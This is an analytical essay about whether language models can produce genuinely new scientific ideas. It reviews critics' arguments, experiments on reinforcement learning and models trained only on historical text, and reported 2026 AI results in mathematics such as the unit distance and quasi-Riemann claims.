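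Fan and colleagues also write that the model "keeps getting better", which is misleading. Every session started from the original weights, so the model that made the edit in session 8 had learned nothing from the earlier sessions, and its edit replaced the one from session 2 instead of building on it. The rising scores could easily be a coincidence, since three different scores in random order have a one in six chance of rising each time. Fan and colleagues leave sessions that start from an edited model for future work.

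The model also partly repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged by filling eight rows of one table with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 problems. The model found the table and limited its extreme values. That change alone would have restored accuracy to 55 percent, close to the original 58.5. But the model did not identify exactly how far the damage extended. It made the same change to 19 healthy tables, and the copy reached only 33 percent.

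Smaller versions of Qwen either made no edit or broke themselves. Fan and colleagues say this ability emerges with scale, but they compare only one session of each smaller model, all from the same family. The pattern is plausible, though other sessions might have gone differently.

### Has one new idea led to another?

None of these experiments shows a model having a new idea, storing it in its weights and then using it to reach a second new idea. The session that ended with the edit to layer 8 came closest to cumulative discovery. The model made a guess about its own behaviour, found that it was wrong, and used the result to choose where to look next. Each step depended on the ones before, and the final edit worked on new problems.

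But this progress took place in the context window. The model doing the research kept its original weights, and its edits only changed the copy it was testing. So a frozen model could build on its own findings over a few hours, which fits Byrnes's view that the difficulty grows with the amount of learning required. The edit made the copy better at finishing maths answers, but nobody tested whether it also made the copy better at studying itself.

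Researchers could test whether the weights matter by giving two copies of a model the same discovery, one as notes and the other through training, and then giving both a problem that requires it. If the trained copy regularly got further, even when the other had all the notes in view, this would support Byrnes and Lee. If the copies did equally well over a long series of discoveries, frozen weights would seem to be a much smaller limitation than Byrnes and Lee think.

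## Can a system trained on human text produce an idea that the text does not imply?

Strictly speaking, a text implies only what follows from it logically, so a set of axioms implies even the theorems nobody expected. Scientists more often need ideas that the evidence suggests but doesn't prove. In 1911, two physicists could have read everything relevant to gravity and still disagreed about what to try next. Several critics think language models can't produce ideas of this kind, each for a different reason.

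### Filling the gaps between known ideas

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was an excellent student and, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he worries that AI companies are building systems with the same weakness. He calls what models do "manifold filling". A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly in a space of many dimensions. In his analogy, known ideas are points on the surface, and models fill in the points between them without ever leaving it. Wolf contrasts this with Copernicus, who proposed that the earth goes round the sun, contradicting nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that in discovery and art people usually want the most interesting result, not the most likely one.

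Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes a related argument. *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), an automatic summary of a podcast, reports that he pictures a model as an enormous table. Each row represents a possible prompt and holds the probability of every next token. Training covers a tiny share of the rows, and the model fills in the others from those it has seen. According to the summary, Misra concludes that models can move around a manifold but can't create one, so a model trained on pre-1915 physics would never have found relativity. The summary misspells his name, so its exact wording is unreliable.

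The surface is a helpful picture, but it gives no reason why a model's prediction couldn't be a discovery. Every row that the model fills in for a new prompt is a prediction that the training text didn't contain. Harvey's idea of the heart as a pump was a discovery, even though it lies "between" two familiar things.

Wolf's own examples also suggest a weaker claim than the one he makes. Copernicus cited ancient writers who had thought that the earth moved, so the idea was already in books he knew. He took it seriously when almost nobody else did. A model trained on the same books would have given the idea a low probability, but it could still have produced it.

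Wolf's other example is CRISPR, which he describes as a known bacterial immune system that scientists thought of using to edit genes 25 years after its discovery. But researchers recognised the repeated DNA sequences' role in immunity only in the 2000s, having found the sequences in 1987. The 2012 proposal to use the system for editing came with experiments showing how to direct one of its enzymes to cut chosen DNA, and researchers could not have got those results just by questioning textbooks.

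### When does improbable mean impossible?

In its last step, a language model gives each token *i* a score *zᵢ* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*).

The exponential is always positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every text. (Some software discards the least likely tokens before choosing, which does make some texts impossible.) If a text has probability *p*, the model needs about 1/*p* attempts to produce it, and the chance of producing it at least once in *k* attempts is

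1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

So "cannot" has to mean "too improbable to find". Suppose a new idea takes 500 tokens to explain. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and no company could generate enough samples to find it. At 99 percent per token, it would appear about once in 150 attempts. Many different passages can express the same idea, which improves the odds, but small differences in the probability of each token still determine whether a search is practical.

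This reply is weak by itself, because it applies equally to a program that types letters at random. Like Gwern's daydreaming loop, a search through a million attempts needs a verifier that rejects nearly all the wrong ones.

With an exact verifier, the generator can be very simple. In 2000, as Wolfram describes in *Can AI Solve Science?*, he looked for the simplest possible axiom for logic. The simplest system then known used nine operations. He had a computer list the possibilities in order, and it found a single axiom with six, which he then proved correct with a theorem-proving program. Wolfram writes that he could never have constructed it himself. The search required no insight into logic because the candidates were short enough to list and he could check them exactly.

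Wolfram is more doubtful about neural networks. He trained small ones on part of a regular wave, and they reproduced that part but mostly failed to continue it. Making them larger helped but did not solve the problem.

### Discoveries and mistakes from the same source

A good generator has to give true new statements much more probability than random typing would. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how much probability is available for such statements.

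In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a theorem about hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. It uses the number of monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a survey of a forest records many bird species only once, it probably missed others. In the same way, many monofacts suggest that the text left out many true statements. A model whose probabilities match, on average, how often statements occur in the world has to reserve some probability for these missing truths. But the theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

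Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, no learning algorithm could discover anything. This is the extreme case of an idea that the text doesn't imply. The text gives no reason to prefer the idea to any other unseen statement, so a person who had only the text couldn't discover it either.

They therefore add a frontier of unseen statements that the text makes plausible. Each has a probability between *α* and *β* of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to mistakes on the frontier then satisfies

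*α* / (1 − *α*) ≤ discoveries / mistakes ≤ *β* / (1 − *β*).

For example, if every statement on the frontier has a 5 percent chance of being true, the model makes 19 mistakes for each discovery. It can improve the ratio by choosing statements that are more likely to be true, but these tend to be less ambitious. The formula describes what a model generates, so a verifier could still remove the mistakes afterwards.

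The theory also implies a limit on how often discoveries appear. If we ignore errors from sampling and from badly matched probabilities, their share of the output is at most *β* times the monofact rate, which is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. If the monofact rate is 10 percent and *β* is one half, at most 5 percent of the output would be discoveries.

To test this, the researchers trained models on datasets with different monofact rates. They asked the models for chemical formulas with certain properties, or for changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a certain pattern of gene activity. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched one in data from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with higher monofact rates made more discoveries, in both fields and in two model families.

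This is good evidence that a model can produce a correct answer that its training text left open. But these answers are new items of a familiar kind, and Boden would call producing them exploration. The theory also assumes that the frontier exists and doesn't explain how a radically new idea would get onto it.

### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models can't reach some ideas because of how scientists form them. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A doctor uses deduction when she predicts that a child will have a rash because she knows the child has measles and measles causes a rash. She uses induction when she sees many children with measles and a rash, and concludes that measles causes the rash. She uses abduction when she infers something that would explain what she sees,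 such as when she sees a rash and guesses that the cause is measles.

According to the AI news site The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from a known list, as the doctor does, but doubts that they can invent a cause that no text has described. This claim is narrower than the one in his abstract, which says that language models lack the mechanism for abduction.

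Zahavy's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The best-known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks it would more likely have added a planet than developed a new theory of space and time.

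Einstein instead imagined a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity as he fell. He also imagined a physicist in an elevator that accelerates through empty space. If she lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, as if they had fallen under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

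The remaining work took years. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann found the right mathematics, the geometry of curved spaces, and came very close to the right equations. They gave up those equations because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915, a week after showing that his theory predicted Mercury's orbit.

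Zahavy thinks a machine could do most of this later work. In his view, a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and existing systems could in principle find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein. A model might even have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light. But he thinks it couldn't have found the equivalence principle, because Einstein reached it by simulating physical sensations, not by manipulating words.

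Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that learns to simulate an environment and how it responds to actions. A video generator can show an apple falling because apples usually fall in videos. DeepMind's Genie also lets a user act inside the scene it generates. Zahavy hopes that later versions will let an AI cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. He proposes this only for the physical sciences and has not tested it.

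The simulation seems to add little. Newton had already found in experiments with pendulums that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and later physicists had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. A simulated elevator would show the same fact again. Einstein's advance was to treat the fact as a law of nature instead of a coincidence, and Zahavy's argument does not show that this required a body or a picture. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but someone else might have made the same inference on paper.

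The argument about prediction error applies to how a network learns. Once the network is trained, a user can tell it to look for contradictions between theories, which Zahavy agrees is feasible. That search could have led it to the problem of gravity, since other physicists, including Henri Poincaré and Gunnar Nordström, also tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity.

Better evidence supports a related worry, that models learn to predict without finding the underlying law. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* relates this to the difference between Kepler,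 who described how the planets move, and Newton, who explained it. But the model was small and trained only on orbits, and it had no way to propose a law, test it on another planetary system and revise it, which is how a physicist would have noticed the error.

### Trying and evaluating

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2026 speech that discovery requires a system to try something, evaluate the result and keep what works. He thinks generative systems lack this process because supervised learning trains them to imitate examples, which involves neither trying things nor evaluating the results.

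The Decoder reports that Sutton means only models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. He credits several other systems with true discovery, including AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, in which a language model writes programs and can run them. Both contain language models. If Sutton is right, the limit applies to a model that only continues text, and developers can avoid it by adding a way to test the results.

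Reinforcement learning also puts trying and evaluating into the training itself. For a maths problem with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, and a program gives each a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. In its simplest form, the training step after each solution *y* to a problem *x* is

*θ*′ = *θ* + *η*(*r* − *b*)∇log *p*(*y* | *x* ; *θ*),

where *b* is the average reward for that problem and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the solution more likely. Solutions that do better than average become more likely, and the others less likely.

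If every attempt fails, *r* − *b* is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and makes 16 attempts per training step, has a 1.6 percent chance of learning anything from a given step. So reinforcement learning can make a rare success common, but only after the model has succeeded by chance.

### New abilities, or old ones more often?

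*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. It measures pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

A made-up example shows why *k* matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

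Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones the base model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. A base model can reach the right number through bad reasoning if it guesses often enough, but the researchers read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid ones.

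Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the success rate over many attempts barely improved or fell.

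A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1 percent, so failing every time doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability. The starting model had also learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it wasn't a base model in Yue and colleagues' sense.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), offers a cleaner test because the researchers invented the skills. They taught a model functions that change strings of letters, and gave the functions meaningless names so that the model couldn't know them from its earlier training. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then helped the model with longer combinations it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems helped much less.

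These results conflict less than they seem to. If two independent steps each succeed once in 1,000 attempts, both succeed once in a million. If training raises each success rate to one half, both succeed a quarter of the time. The model could already perform each step, but after training it can find a combination that it would almost never have found before.

Reinforcement learning doesn't easily reward asking a good question. The training problems need answers that a program can check, so someone must have already decided that each problem was worth solving. Wolf's objection therefore still holds for asking questions. He expected models to find elegant proofs soon and said he wouldn't count them as revolutions, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him by his own standard.

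### Choosing the idea before the words

Predicting the next token may also be an inefficient way to learn originality. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) tested this with small artificial tasks, some based on Boden's combinational creativity and others on her exploratory creativity.

In one task, a model learns about a network of parents and children from triples that list two siblings and then their parent. It then has to write new, correct triples. The easy method is to choose a parent first and then name two of its children. But the parent comes last in the training text, so a model that learns to predict each token from the ones before it can look up the parent from the two siblings without learning to choose the parent first. It therefore has trouble writing a new triple from the beginning.

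The researchers counted outputs that were correct, different from one another and absent from the training data. Models that learned to predict several tokens together did better than those that learned one token at a time. Putting a random string at the start of each example also helped. With a new string, the model could write something different even when the software always picked the most likely token. Randomness seems to work better when it comes before the model writes its first word.

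The tasks are tiny, and each has an exact test of correctness. None of them requires a model to change the rules, which is what Boden means by transformation. A model might also avoid the difficulty by writing down the parent in a reasoning trace before it names the children. The experiments are therefore better evidence that next-token prediction is inefficient than that it prevents new ideas.

### Models that know nothing after 1900, 1913 or 1930

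The most direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang's article, which draws on a report in *Nature*, he gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the suggestion, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the observations.

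This is weak evidence that models can't make such discoveries, because it tested a weak model. Much less text survives from before 1900 than modern models train on, and its quality is poor. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that scanning errors were a serious problem. In controlled tests, a model trained on standard machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions using the same amount of computing. Cleaning up the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 percent.

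The opposite problem is that later knowledge can get into the training text, for example when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960. Talkie's training text included facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, although Levine and colleagues write that historical models are free of contamination "by construction". Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If it had described a helicopter or a photocopier, two of the later inventions that Levine and colleagues suggest as tests, nobody could have been sure that it had worked out the idea itself.

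*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check whether text from after 1913 leaked into a model's training data. The check measures the probability that the model assigns to a dated description of each of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, then tests the model with questions about the event. If the model recalls events from after 1913, its training data probably include later text. A model that passes may still have been trained on later text, because it may be unable to recall an event that its training data describe.

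Levine and colleagues have had one clearer but modest success. They gave a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, to models trained on text from before 1931, and the models could then write some correct programs. No book from the 1920s explains how to do this, but the examples introduced the concept, so the models only had to extend an idea, not originate one.

Nearly every physicist in 1911 would also have failed Hassabis's test. A fair comparison would give a model as many attempts as physicists made, and a way to tell which attempt was right. Identifying the right one would have been hard in 1911, because the decisive measurements of starlight bending near the sun were still years away.

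A more practical test is to ask a strong current model about discoveries made after its training, as Wolf suggested and as Uzunoglu and colleagues did on a small scale. *InquiTree* (2026) found that agents did worse on research problems from papers published after their knowledge cutoffs than on problems from earlier papers, and concluded that they can't yet extrapolate reliably to new science. But the agents may have remembered parts of the earlier papers, which would raise their scores on those papers without showing any inability to handle the later ones. With only 30 papers and some estimated cutoff dates, the study can't separate these explanations.

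## Are there new ideas in the mathematics that models produced in 2026?

An unsolved problem in mathematics is a cleaner test, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting years for a measurement. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had solved hundreds of such problems, including several that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. People posed nearly all of these problems. Specialists who have studied the best solutions mostly describe them as unexpected uses of known mathematics, although one or two may contain a new method.

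### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*.

Erdős saw that a grid can do better if one picks a longer distance and then shrinks the whole grid until that distance is one unit. A point *a* steps across and *b* steps up is √(*a*² + *b*²) away. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Multiplying 65 by the prime 17 gives a distance with 32 neighbours, and further primes of the right kind keep doubling the number. But the distance grows too, so the grid has to be much bigger before most points have all these neighbours. The number of pairs ends up at about

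*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent creeps towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. It treats the grid point *a* steps across and *b* steps up as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference is a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4*i*)/5. That number equals (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*), which comes from factoring 5 into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Other primes that factor this way produce more numbers of size 1.

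Erdős in effect kept this number system and used more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems:

1. Take a number system that contains *i* and the solutions of some other equations. Each number in it has *f* complex coordinates instead of one.
2. Fix a denominator and a radius, and collect every number with that denominator whose coordinates all lie within the radius.
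3. Find many numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of them to a number in the collection gives another number in the collection, unless the first was too near the edge.
4. Plot only one coordinate of each collected number. The pairs from step 3 are now one unit apart in the plane.

The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with *f*. As an invented example, if there were at most 100^*f* points and at least 110^*f* pairs, the exponent would be at least log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, however large *f* became. In the simplified proof the exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

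The number of pairs grows fast enough only if the numbers don't become too sparse as *f* grows and the fixed primes keep splitting into many factors. Work from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provides infinite sequences of number systems that meet both conditions. Step 3 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. According to Alon and colleagues, the new ingredient was to let *f* grow without limit.

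### How original was it?

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, explains why people had no reason to try this. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to fix one larger number system and let the radius grow. The calculation then gives Erdős's answer whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

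Most people weren't looking for a counterexample, because Erdős had believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a discoverer would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove it, faith in unusual number systems, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory to see that those systems exist. Few people had all four. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample in about the same amount of time, if anyone had gathered them and asked for one.

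The model was given the problem, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works on automatic theorem proving, says it then worked without human intervention. Most of its reasoning trace consists of attempts to build counterexamples. It went quickly through ideas from many areas, and when it reached the crucial one it worked out the details methodically. Arul Shankar concluded from this that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Luck seems an unlikely explanation. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites a study published in November, which reports that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. That model was already in use in May, so it had probably not trained on the proof.

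Gowers was more reserved about depth. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* yes-or-no choices and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is something like

2*ᵏ* + *t*,

because an expert without hints could try all 2*ᵏ* combinations. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers guesses that this is much shorter than the series an expert would need for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem, which brought unexpected tools into geometry.

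He admits that he is speculating, and hints are easier to choose once the answer is known. Whether to look for a counterexample is a single yes-or-no choice, but it had never occurred to Gowers to look for one. Tsimerman also warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Still, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". This was by any reasonable standard a theorem people cared about, and Wyeth had said in 2025 that no model had produced one.

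### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of this kind undoes it.

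METR credits a counterexample in three or more dimensions to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable. The two-dimensional case remains open. Because the credit is joint, it is unclear which of them had the idea, and METR counts the result as solved with AI help rather than by AI alone. People chose the problem, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the coming century.

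A counterexample that is very hard to find can be very easy to check. Checking this one means calculating one determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. But a counterexample can refute a conjecture without explaining why the conjecture fails, so an easy check is little evidence of how much anyone has learned.

Some counterexamples can lead to further work. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. The mathematician Engel expects others to generalise it into a "little bit of a zoo".

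### An unplanned result about the Riemann hypothesis

In August Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, the function is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The inputs that make it zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every such zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. All of them would then lie on one vertical line.

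Jarred Sumner, the programmer who had ported Bun, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than mathematicians had shown, but it did not prove the hypothesis. According to Claude's own record of the attempts, which Anthropic published, one run produced the argument that gave a share of one half, and another produced the lemma that gave two thirds. Another 30 attempts at the hypothesis itself were refuted, closed or left unused, including two that Claude cancelled before they started.

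Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined the work for Anthropic. Another employee worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who had no part in the project, said the problem "was in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Of the independent judgements of a model's work in 2026, his comes closest to crediting it with a new method.

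People had been trying to raise this share for decades, so Claude didn't invent the question, but it found its own way from the task it was given to a different one that it could solve. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. A daydreaming loop in which the same model judged its own ideas might have discarded this one.

### Ten results, then 372

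On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One solution constructs a group (a collection of operations that one can combine and undo) that no sequence of finite shuffles can imitate closely, which nobody had been able to do before. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs that leave no step unproven. OpenAI said each problem cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

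On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. The model took 88 hours to produce the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

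The 88 hours do not include the human research that came first. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much of the work was done beforehand. The same difficulty had arisen in May, when Wood pointed out that the model's paper on unit distances failed to cite closely related work. She wrote that colleagues would assume a person who did this had not known the work, but the model had in some sense read all of it. Victor Wang asked whether the number theorists whose papers it probably used had expected an AI company to build headline results on them. In OpenAI's favour, mathematicians also build on what they read, and none of those number theorists had applied their results to this problem.

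Another dispute is about whether the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI answers that its models may have found two proofs. Nobody can say whether the solution contains a new idea until mathematicians have understood at least one of the proofs.

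The largest release came on 6 October. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts that claimed results in 372 groups (Quanta Magazine counts 377). If each group counts as one success, the claimed success rate is about 9 percent. Hindustan Times reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of reasoning with the models OpenAI sells. OpenAI did not release the list of failures. If the agents failed mainly on problems that need new methods, that would be strong evidence of a limit, and if the failures looked much like the successes, that would be evidence against one.

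Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) recorded the first three withdrawals. A wrong sign had invalidated one paper and affected two related ones. By the middle of October, three manuscripts had been withdrawn and 14 revised, with revisions to citations and hypotheses as well as proofs. These numbers are small out of 722, but they include only the errors people had found, and many of the papers had had few readers. Only 127 of the 372 results came with Lean proofs.

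### No zeros beyond a fixed line

The October result that impressed mathematicians most was also about the zeta function. One manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a later one claims a weaker bound of 11/12. Mathematicians call any such bound below 1 a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Before that, they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the number of primes up to *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most about *x*^*θ*, ignoring smaller factors. There are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰. With *θ* = 7/8, the estimate is off by at most about 10⁷⁰, and the full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that bound to about 10⁴⁰. So the claim is far weaker than the hypothesis, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says it implies most of the hypothesis's consequences.

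Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it by far AI's most significant achievement in mathematics to date.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although experts had expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Radziwiłł, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Boden's terms, this is an extraordinary example of combination.

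kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that by late October Dunn believed the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. People had edited the proof's manuscript to make it readable, and OpenAI says the zeta work departed from its standard procedure, so the average of three hours per result may be a poor guide to how long this one took.

### What had held up by December

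On 26 October, OpenAI made three more large claims, including that a model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have the full dimension of the space, even if its volume is zero. Hong Wang had received a Fields Medal in July for her work on the three-dimensional case. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya*, the model proved a conjecture about how waves spread, from which Kakeya follows.

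Another was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's model. The hypothesis concerns puzzles where you set *n* switches on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2*ⁿ* steps. The hypothesis says that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The model's proof is supposed to give a method that doesn't. Two of the reviewers, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even with a public Lean proof, people have to check what the formal statement means.

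The last claim was half of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied with the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that a Lean proof of about a million lines addressed the right problem, but "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The proof follows a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in it beyond its great complexity, and thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model contributed persistence and skill in applying someone else's method. Witten guesses that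 a solution to the other half, for which no such programme exists, is "pretty far off".

The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about *n*³ steps. By 2024 people had reduced the exponent to 2.3713, and it can't fall below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries. In October OpenAI claimed a method with an exponent as close as one likes to 9/4, or 2.25, and in a paper published on 24 November it claimed that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. According to the paper, faster multiplication would make it possible to compress many networks, each of which checks a list for repeated items, into one network too small to do the job.

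Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised that anyone could prove any limit above 2 on the exponent. But the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is exactly 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result, so at least one of the two results is wrong. OpenAI's written proof covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof does not, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

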